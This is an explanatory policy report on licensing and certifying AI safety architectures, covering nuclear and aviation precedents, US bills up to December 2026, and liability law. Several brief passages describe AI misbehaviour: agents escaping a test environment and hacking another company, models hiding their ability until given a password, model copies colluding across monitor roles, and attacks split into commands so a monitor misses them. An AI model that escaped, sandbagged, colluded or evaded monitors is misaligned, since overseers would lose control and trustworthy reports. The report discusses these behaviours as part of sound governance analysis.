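# Licensing the safety architecture of AI systems: what a defensible design standard would require and what certification would cost

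## What it means to license a safety architecture

Licensing the safety architecture of an AI system means that a company may not build or release the system until a public authority has approved the arrangements that keep its risks acceptable. Those arrangements include filters on requests and answers, limits on what the system can access, monitoring of its behaviour, and a way to switch it off. Governments already require similar approval for nuclear reactors, aircraft and some medical devices. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed versions of it for the most capable AI models, called frontier models.

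No country appears to have adopted a licensing law for safety architectures. In the United States, Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government still sometimes stops models. CNA also reported that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced ones for nearly three weeks. ARI, an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". A company facing such criteria cannot know beforehand what would satisfy the government, whereas a licensing law would have to put its criteria in writing.

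### Standard, audit, certification, licence

A lift in a block of flats illustrates the difference between a standard, an audit, certification and a licence. A standard is a written statement of what the lift must be or do, for instance that its brakes must hold a full car if the cable snaps. In an audit, an engineer inspects the lift, reads the maintenance records and reports what she finds. In certification, a body with the authority to do so then formally declares that the lift meets the standard. A licence is a permit that the city requires before the owner may run the lift. An owner can pay for an audit that leads to no certificate, and a city can require more than a certificate for a licence, such as proof of insurance.

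The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses these terms in nearly the same way. In its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), certification means that an independent body states, after an independent evaluation, that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. NTIA describes licensing as mandatory certification before release, which is a little too narrow, since a licence can also depend on who the applicant is. Certification can also matter when developers don't need it to release a model. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify frontier developers who volunteer, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The European Union's Code of Practice for frontier models works more like a standard. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes it as a voluntary instrument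 that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

A licence is distinctive because the company must wait until a decision is made. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in 2026, the company could go ahead unless the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge to stop the model. A licence therefore requires the company to show that its system is safe enough, while the draft bill would require the government to show that the system is dangerous. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is closer to a licence because it would make release conditional on federal testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

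### The model and what surrounds it

An AI model, as the term is used here, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, describe the networks behind current AI as millions or billions of artificial neurons in layers, each passing signals to the next. Training uses enormous amounts of data to adjust the weights so that the model does better on the loss function, a mathematical measure of its performance on the task. The weights do nothing on their own. An AI system is the model together with everything that puts it to work: the servers, the software that passes requests to it, the tools it can use (such as a web browser or a company's email), and the people who run it.

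The safety architecture is the part of the system meant to keep its risks acceptable. It consists of the barriers, monitors, permissions, shutdown means and procedures around the model. As a rough test, a part belongs to the safety architecture if removing it would raise the risk without affecting the system's ordinary work. By this test, a rule that confines a web browser to approved sites belongs, but the browser itself does not. The test works less well for the training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that training changed the weights and nobody can remove its effects separately. Refusal is better treated as a property of the model that the architecture may rely on if the developer has evidence for it.

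The safety architecture also includes people. In 2018 a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. Coglianese and Crum recount that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. An examiner of the safety architecture would have had to ask why anyone expected the driver to be watching the road, which a test of how often the model misclassified people in the dark would not have covered.

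### Three ways to write the requirement

A law can require a safety architecture but specify little about what the architecture should contain. Coglianese and Crum distinguish rules that set a design or a level of performance from rules that require a company to manage its own risks. The type of rule determines what an authority would check.

A design rule specifies what a company must build. In 2023, Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed one to a Senate committee when he asked for a federal requirement of "safety brakes" on highly capable AI models in critical infrastructure (Smith, 2023). Compliance is fairly easy to check, since an inspector can look for the brake, but whoever writes the rule has to know the right design in advance. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI tools. A developer can obey the ban and still produce a model that discriminates, because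 the model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes that correlate with race. The ban may also prevent the developer from checking for this discrimination.

A result rule fixes an outcome and leaves the means to the company. Anthropic's draft bill uses one to limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA, the model would have to foreseeably and imminently threaten to cause losses above $1 billion or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Result rules suit products with one clear job. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same performance test as any other brake. A general-purpose model has no single job, and nobody can run a trial of a billion-dollar catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes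 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that the incidents leading laboratories have disclosed involved no damage on that scale and no widespread deaths. A regulator therefore has no record of such events against which to check a forecast. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) is sceptical of performance standards for general-purpose AI on the ground that they are hard to monitor and enforce.

A management rule requires the company to run a process for finding and controlling risks, and the authority checks that process. The same draft bill includes rules of this type. According to Baker Botts' summary, large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by outside evaluators. Coglianese and Crum prefer this approach because, they argue, AI products differ too much from one another and change too fast for fixed rules, and developers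 know more about them than regulators do. They compare it to a leash, which allows movement but protects bystanders only while somebody holds the other end. A company can follow its process conscientiously and still release something dangerous, because the rule specifies neither the design nor the result.

Any of these rules can be vague or exact. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is vague, while an obligation to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol is exact. Both examples come from *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which finds that exact rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments start with broad principles under close oversight and become more specific as they learn. This recommendation depends on several stated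 assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them. If that is right, it favours a licence in which the company proposes a safety architecture and the authority decides whether it is good enough. American nuclear law has a developed version of that arrangement.

### How the United States certifies a reactor design

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a reactor design before anyone has applied to build a plant. Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure, described below as of July 2026 from the text in eCFR's *Standard Design Certifications*.

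The designer submits a safety analysis of the whole facility, detailed enough for the Commission to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design. The analysis must describe the barriers that an accident would have to breach before radioactive material could escape. The designer must also assume that the core has released radioactive fission products into the containment structure around it, and calculate the radiation dose to someone on the boundary of the plant's exclusion area. That dose may not exceed 25 rem in any two-hour period after the release begins.

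An application of this kind must satisfy all three types of rule. The NRC's general design criteria set minimum requirements for the design of water-cooled plants, the dose limit specifies a result, and the requirement to run a quality assurance programme governs the designer's management. The balance among the three is shifting. In March 2026 the NRC approved a separate, voluntary route called Part 53. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that applicants using it propose their own risk measures and performance objectives in place of the older routes' more prescriptive requirements.

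The Commission then opens a rulemaking, invites public comment, and refers the application to an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under section 52.54, the Commission may certify the design if it makes several findings, chiefly that there is "reasonable assurance" that the design conforms with the Atomic Energy Act and the Commission's regulations. It must also find that the applicant is technically qualified and that the proposed inspections and tests would show whether a finished plant matches the design. Section 52.54 contains no numerical threshold for reasonable assurance, so the Commission judges from the evidence whether there is enough.

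The certificate is a regulation, not a licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC More than Doubles Duration of Reactor Design Certifications* (2025), approval of the design does not by itself authorise anyone to construct or operate a plant. A power company still needs a licence for its own plant on its own site. If it uses a certified design, the NRC treats the questions settled in the certification as resolved. The NRC may impose new requirements on that design only on listed grounds, such as adequate protection of the public or the correction of a material error. Licensing can also be faster, because hearing rules that the NRC published in November 2026 allow a lighter track for contested applications that refer to a certified design, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

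The NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*, updated in February 2025, lists only seven certified designs and one amendment. Later that year, the Commission extended the life of a certificate from 15 to 40 years, and its approval of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor now runs to 2046 (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*). In July 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing the rules on altering certified designs while keeping reasonable assurance as the basis for its safety findings (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

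### What carries over to AI

Much of this would work for AI. An authority could examine a safety architecture once and let later deployments rely on the result. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed something similar for applications built on licensed models, with automatic approval for submissions that are substantially similar to existing licences and bring no significant gain in capability. Inspections and tests would also be needed, because someone would have to check that the monitors and permissions running in a data centre match the approved documents. The most useful thing to borrow may be the assumed release from the core. A reactor designer has to assume that the core has failed and work out what the remaining barriers achieve. The authority could likewise require an AI developer to assume that the model is attempting something harmful and show what would stop it.

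The timescale of reactor certification does not suit AI. AI developers replace their leading models within months and alter the software around them even more often. When Westinghouse wanted changes to the certified AP1000, the NRC amended its regulations to reflect them (NRC, 2021). If an AI developer had to wait for a new regulation for each change, the approved version might be obsolete before the approval arrived. A promise not to reopen settled questions would also be riskier for the public. It makes sense for reactors because the main hazards are familiar and regulators have decades of operating experience. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly. If so, an authority that bound itself for many years would be committing to its early guesses.

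The more serious difficulty is that nobody can specify how a model will behave in the way a reactor designer can specify a plant. The designer gives the NRC the facility's materials, general arrangement and approximate dimensions, and an inspector can later compare the finished plant with the documents. An AI developer chooses the data, the network's structure and the loss function, but training produces the weights. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* points to the intrinsic opacity of how such algorithms reach their results, and Coglianese and Crum note that configuration changes during training can cause wild fluctuations in what a model does. Even if a developer disclosed the entire training recipe, the authority would still know rather little about how the finished model would act.

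Part 52 lets an applicant leave certain site-specific parts of the plant, such as the cooling-water intake, out of the certificate, as long as the application states what those parts must satisfy and how someone could verify it. An AI certificate could treat the model the same way. The authority would approve the barriers and require any model placed behind them to stay below stated levels of dangerous capability. The analogy is strained, since a water intake is peripheral to a reactor and the model is the source of the danger. The approach also assumes that someone can measure those capabilities reliably. And many of the monitors that developers use are themselves trained models, so part of the certified architecture would also lack a specification.

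None of this rules out a licence for AI safety architectures, but a legislature could not simply copy nuclear licensing law and change the terminology. It would have to decide what a design must show before an authority could reasonably approve it. It would also need to estimate how much the fees and engineering would cost, how much delay the process would cause, and how much it would reduce competition.

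## What the licence would attach to: company, model, design or deployment

A law that licenses AI has to specify what needs the licence. Proposals since 2023 would variously license the company that develops AI, the model it trains, the design of the system around the model, or the use of that system. The choice determines when a developer must go back to the licensing authority.

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for its customers. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and can reach only a short list of websites. A second model monitors the agent, and staff can cut it off at any time. An authority has approved this arrangement. Six months later the developer replaces the agent's model with a newly trained, stronger one and changes nothing else. Whether the developer needs a new licence depends on what the existing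 licence covers.

### The company

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an American AI law. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under the senators' framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would have to show that it ran programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. These are management requirements, so the oversight body would mainly judge how the company works.

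Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework, released on 1 October 2026 but not yet introduced as a bill, goes much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer and a board with seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

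Jayapal's model is the national bank charter, but an agency grants bank charters. If Congress voted on each large company, a question about safety programmes would become a political one, and members would face pressure from the company's supporters and opponents.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework neither defines "AI company" nor explains how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Amazon's obligations would depend on both. It sells cloud computing, offers other firms' models through that service, develops its own Nova models and runs a large retail business. Under the framework, a chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and could not own a retail business. Amazon would therefore have to break itself up if it counted as an AI company. If it could avoid this by moving Nova into a subsidiary, the charter might change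 little.

The most severe penalty would also be hard to use. The government could withdraw a charter for egregious conduct, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens to a corporate death penalty. An authority would hesitate to impose it on a company whose models run in hospitals and government offices, and the company would know that. The framework also includes milder sanctions, such as civil penalties, and the authority would probably rely mostly on those.

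The advantage of a company licence is that it can cover everything the company does, including work on models it never sells. But like other management rules, it does not determine the result, and ten years is a long time between reapprovals. Jayapal's framework addresses this by separately requiring that high-risk systems be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. That requirement is a product licence, and most of the technical scrutiny would happen at that stage.

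### The model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two points at which a government could license a model. Under a deployment licence, a developer may train any model but needs permission to release it widely. To get and keep that permission, it must show that it meets a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must put a medicine through trials before selling it. Under a development licence, the developer needs permission to create the model. It might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the next training run.

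The argument for the earlier licence is that a model can do harm before release. Thieves can steal it, staff can use it internally, and some models may never go on sale because the developer prefers to sell what they produce. This argument grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A licence for wide release would not have covered this incident because it happened during a test.

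Licensing development is less common than licensing sale, but Anderljung and colleagues find American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it, even for research, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues consider licences justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other forms of regulation look inadequate. They warned in 2023 that requiring licences for the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

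Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea into a complete procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. The procedure covers any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that excluded every model in existence at the time. It has five phases, and the company needs approval from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration to move from each to the next. For concreteness, the report places this agency in the Department of Energy.

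The company first consults the agency informally while it is still collecting ideas, so that it can plan features whose safety it can later demonstrate. At the end of this phase, it reports how much computing it intends to use. Projects below the threshold normally leave the process at this point, though the agency may keep one that is just below it or has an unusual architecture.

Next the company applies for permission to train. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the application, which describes the model, its training data and the setting where the company plans to deploy it. The company must also give a training schedule, set out its safety measures and show that its data centres are secure. The most original requirement is a forecast of how well the model will perform at a series of checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model. The company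 must give a margin of error and support each forecast with evidence. The agency uses these forecasts to decide how much protection the training run needs.

During training, the company tests each checkpoint against its forecast. If a result falls outside the margin, the company must revise its later predictions. The board can also halt the run, for example if the model already matches the best in the world only a third of the way through training. Meanwhile, to prepare for the final examination, the agency leads on a certification basis, which lists everything the company must demonstrate, and the company leads on a plan of experiments to demonstrate it.

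In aviation, such lists are exact. A twin-engined airliner, for instance, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. The FAA adds special conditions for new designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* does not attempt such a list for AI. Like Schuett and colleagues, it recommends starting with broad principles, and it ranks the difficulty of writing a complete list among the most serious obstacles to the scheme.

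After training, the company runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it in a more restricted setting where the requirement does not apply. A successful applicant receives instructions for keeping the model safe and a model deployment card, which states the only conditions under which the model can lawfully be deployed.

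The last phase continues for as long as the model is in use. The company reports incidents, and the agency carries out inspections and can suspend the certificate. They retest the model with the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities, since a model can become more dangerous when someone invents a better way to use it. The company may retrain a released model to correct a fault without taking it out of service, but it must notify the agency and, if the change is significant, repeat some of the tests.

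*Certified Safe* insists on regulating the model itself, not the systems built from it. The safety architecture would still be regulated indirectly, because the deployment card may prescribe shutdown procedures, outside monitoring and human oversight. The agency would therefore review an architecture again with each new model and never certify it separately.

The hardest case for this scheme is a developer that obtains approval for one model and runs another. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. Researchers have shown that an AI model can similarly imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. A developer could also copy a newly trained model and use it internally before the agency had finished examining it. *Certified Safe* describes unauthorised deployment as a deep problem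 that the available remedies, such as whistleblower protection and technical checks on hardware, cannot yet solve.

A fixed computing threshold can also become outdated. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, or weights. By late 2023, Mistral-7B outperformed it with only 7 billion. If developers keep finding ways to achieve the same performance with less computing, the threshold will miss models as capable as those that once needed a licence. Lowering it would cover these models, but also many harmless ones.

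Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is much simpler. It would require developers of models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and give the testers what they needed, including the weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that the model must reach, so a developer that cooperated fully would meet the condition for deployment even if its model did badly. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so the bill is better understood as preparation for a licence than as a finished one.

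### The design

Licensing the design comes closest to licensing a safety architecture, but proposals for it are the least developed. The most concrete is Microsoft's 2023 proposal for "safety brakes". The government would decide which AI systems in control of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, needed a brake. Operators would have to build it in and test it regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, which could apply the brake themselves if the operator's means of doing so failed. An applicant would have to prove that both ways of stopping the system worked, whatever the model's abilities. But a coding agent that controls no infrastructure would not need a brake, however much damage it could do to other companies' computers.

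Eric Drexler's 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* describes a more ambitious structure. He suggests that people can use AI for very large tasks without handing them to a single agent that pursues its own plan. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and other systems carry it out in limited steps while monitors watch for trouble. The essay does not propose legislation, but a legislature could turn the idea into a rule by allowing only systems with an approved structure to run. The applicant would then have to prove that the planner had no means of acting, that the critic was independent of the planner, and that a person with enough time and information really made the choice.

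Suppose a developer builds this structure with copies of the same model in every role. The documents show the planner, the critic and the monitor as separate components, so an examiner who checked only the structure would approve the system. But all three have the same weights. If training has given the model a blind spot, the critic will overlook what the planner overlooked. If the model has an aim that its developer would not want, its copies may help one another pursue it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one weakness defeats several barriers at once.

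The authority could require different models in different roles, but two models trained on much the same data may still share faults. The examiner eventually has to look at the models, which reduces the saving from a single examination.

A list of approved designs would also become outdated. If the law allowed only one design and somebody invented a safer one, the inventor would have to wait for the law to change. The FAA's special conditions suggest a remedy, since they let the agency write new requirements for a new kind of aircraft without replacing its existing rules. But they also leave much to the agency's judgement, and a fixed list was supposed to reduce that discretion.

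### The deployment

ControlAI would require three separate licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*, and would have to submit plans for managing the risks and shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud providers above a certain size would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the application's purposes and the sectors where they expected people to use it.

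A bipartisan commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission would run the system. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model or application to be shut down. ControlAI wants the application licence partly to stop companies from building a model that can do almost anything and then seeking approval for one narrow use of it.

The application licence suits a product with a definite job, such as software that reads X-rays. It is a poor fit for a general assistant, which may help a chemist with a synthesis, a bank with a spreadsheet and a teenager with homework. The assistant's developer could truthfully declare every purpose and sector, and the authority would then again have to judge the whole model. If the authority insisted on narrower declarations, it would have to process a very large number of them.

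ControlAI's compute licence has an oddly low threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly what a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only from clusters a thousand times as powerful. A data centre at ControlAI's threshold would need more than three years at full speed to perform the 10²⁵ operations that trigger a training licence, so the rule would cover many university and company machines that are unlikely to train a frontier model.

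Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights could run it on a few chips, below the threshold, without a cloud provider to check their identity. They would still need an application licence by law, but the authority would have no easy way to know they existed.

Where a company runs the system on its own servers, software could do some of the checking. The authority might issue a digital permit listing the exact version of the model, the tools it could use and the barriers around it, and the servers could be set to start only systems that matched it. This would make it harder to obtain approval for one model and run another, provided that the company could not tamper with the check, but it would not improve the authority's decision about whether to approve the system in the first place.

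### Swapping the model

Under a company licence, the developer of the coding agent can make the swap without asking permission, and its licence remains valid. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it would still be expected to test the new model and register information about it. Under Jayapal's framework, the developer would keep its charter, but the new agent would need federal approval before release if it counted as a high-risk system.

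Under a model licence, the result would be nearly the opposite. If the new model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the developer would have needed permission from the agency in *Certified Safe* before training began, so applying now would be too late. The earlier approval of the sandbox and the monitor would only be useful evidence. If the new model is the old one with some extra training, a notification and a sample of tests might be enough. If an efficient training method kept the stronger model below the threshold, it might need no approval.

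The design licence produces the most worrying result. The certificate still applies because the developer has not changed the structure, but the authority approved a monitor that could keep up with the old model. The same monitor now has to watch a stronger model that may be better at hiding what it does. The certificate would therefore need the limit on model capability suggested earlier.

Under ControlAI's scheme, the new model might need its own training licence. The application would qualify for automatic approval only if the swap brought no significant gain in capability, and here the gain is clearly significant. In less obvious cases, the developer would have an incentive to understate the gain, so someone else would have to measure it.

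The answers change if the developer keeps the old model and gives the agent access to customers' email. The company licence is again unaffected. A design licence should now require a new examination, because the agent can reach something outside the sandbox that it could not reach before. A licence covering only the model would not require one, since the weights are the same. *Certified Safe* would catch the change only because the deployment card forbids every use that it does not list.

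So an authority cannot license a safety architecture alone. It seems most workable to pair a design certificate that carries such a limit with a separate finding that a particular model falls below it. The developer could then replace a model with a similar one fairly quickly, but the authority would reopen the examination for a much stronger model or a new tool. A company licence could also help by covering security and internal use.

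### Powers to block

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 and the draft bill it showed to lawmakers in October would let the government block dangerous models but would not require developers to get permission first. In the example, the developer could install the stronger model whenever it liked, unless the government had noticed the danger in time to go to court.

Several proposals in Congress take a similar approach. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The executive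 branch can stop a model without either law, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

Mandatory testing alone does not make such a power a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that it might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist.

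As the institute's objection shows, the main difference between the two approaches in practice is what happens when the authority is short of staff. A licence makes the developer wait, while a deadline of this sort lets an unexamined model through. A legislature that does not intend to pay for enough examiners should therefore consider who will bear the consequences before choosing between them.

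### Congress in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Federal review before release was still voluntary. An executive order President Trump signed in June invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The legislation that had advanced furthest did not concern licences. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had divided their Great American AI Act into 11 bills, and the House Science Committee approved those before it in the summer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped then that a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee.

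The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

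Two newer plans show where the next Congress might start. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and another power to block dangerous models, this one for emergencies. States would be free to adopt stronger protections.

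Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October is closer to certification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a covered model. How close this comes to a licence depends on whether a failed audit would block the release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted before the election that she could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won.

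Lau and colleagues think states may act sooner, since Democrats also took six governorships. But a licence is a poor fit for a single state, and *Certified Safe* argues that such an approval system would need federal legislation to be effective.

Any licensing bill would have difficulty getting enough votes in Congress. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome determined opposition, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a hoax. To override a veto, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

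## What makes a design defensible

Whatever a licence attaches to, people will challenge the design behind it. A "defensible" design might be one that withstands any of three challenges, each with a different test. Outside researchers may claim that the safeguards do not work, and the technical test is whether the argument that the system is safe survives expert scrutiny. The victims of an accident may sue the developer, and the legal test is whether the developer can show in court that it took reasonable care. A company that fails to get a licence may take the authority to court, and the administrative test is whether the authority's decision rests on published criteria and would survive review.

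A design can be legally defensible even if experts find a flaw in it. Suppose the authority has a published rule that a monitor must check every command before a coding agent runs it. A developer complies, and the authority approves the design. Experts then show that the monitor misses any attack that the agent splits into several harmless-looking commands. A court would probably still uphold the approval, because judges who review an agency's decision mostly ask whether it followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and do not redo the engineering analysis.

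Suppose that nobody knows how to build a monitor that catches split attacks. The developer uses the best monitor available, warns its customers and limits what the agent can reach. A court might well find that the developer took reasonable care, although experts would still reject a claim that the agent is safe. Conversely, experts may agree that a system's overall risk is low, and the developer may still lose in court because a cheap precaution would have prevented one particular accident.

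### Negligence and safer designs

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that American courts often judge a breach by the customs and standards of the industry. But following custom is not always a defence. In 1932 a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which could have picked up storm warnings, fell short of due care, even though going without one was common practice at the time. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one.

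Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, put the comparison into algebra in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is careless to omit a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a second monitor for the coding agent would cost $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The monitor would save an expected $5 million a year, so the developer would be careless to omit it even if no competitor had one. If it reduced the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected $1 million a year, and the developer could reasonably do without it. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these two cases apart.

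Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, may already carry legal weight because a court could use them as evidence of reasonable practice. Following such a framework would give a careful developer only limited protection, since the developer could follow it in full and still omit a safeguard that a court would consider necessary.

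In product liability cases, courts examine the product instead of the maker's conduct. Under the American Law Institute's 1997 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts have not settled how far this test applies to AI models. If it does apply, it will probably affect the safety architecture more than the model. If a coding agent leaked a plaintiff's data, she could point to a specific alternative, such as a sandbox with no access to email, but she would struggle to describe an alternative set of weights and prove that it would have behaved better. The developer might answer that an agent without email would be much less useful, and the court would have to weigh that loss against the reduction in risk.

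Models whose weights anyone can download are a hard case. Ball points out that a developer can always put stronger safeguards on a model whose weights it keeps private. A plaintiff could therefore always name a safer alternative, and the developer might be liable however careful it had been.

### The argument for protecting certified developers

Many states already give companies a defence if their product had federal approval or met federal standards, according to Ball. His proposal to reward voluntary certification with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would go further. A government commission would license the private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. The protection would cover claims in tort, the law of injuries and losses. The argument has five premises:

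1. A general-purpose model is a platform technology, like the telephone network or the electricity grid, and the law does not make the providers of such platforms pay for their customers' misuse.
2. Developers can be liable for harms that they could reasonably foresee. People use intelligence for everything they do, so almost no misuse of a highly intelligent model would count as unforeseeable.
3. If liability is that broad, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first safety standards case by case, and developers will not know them in advance.
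4. Specialist certifiers can write better standards and check compliance before anyone gets hurt.
5. Developers will volunteer for this scrutiny if they get something valuable in return, and relief from unpredictable lawsuits is valuable.

The analogy behind the first premise is only partly right. A telephone company carries a fraudster's words, whereas a model may write them. Ball observes that platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the analogy supports protection only in exchange for oversight. Nuclear operators, by contrast, are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, as Kierans and colleagues note, and they would hold AI companies responsible for misuse in the same way. A frontier model seems more like a telephone line when it drafts a letter, but more like nuclear material when it helps to design a pathogen.

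Ball supports the second premise with a thought experiment in which humans are still apes and one of them finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. She fences it off and sells the water. Surely she should not be liable for everything that anyone ever does with intelligence, but negligence law would not make her liable for all of it. A plaintiff would have to name a precaution she unreasonably failed to take, such as refusing a customer who had said he planned a murder. The example works better against strict liability, under which a seller is liable no matter how careful she was.

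More evidence supports the third premise. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave few precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Ball reports estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort litigation, compared with 85 per cent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for vaccine and aircraft manufacturers and many others. Ball acknowledges that later reforms have made the system more predictable.

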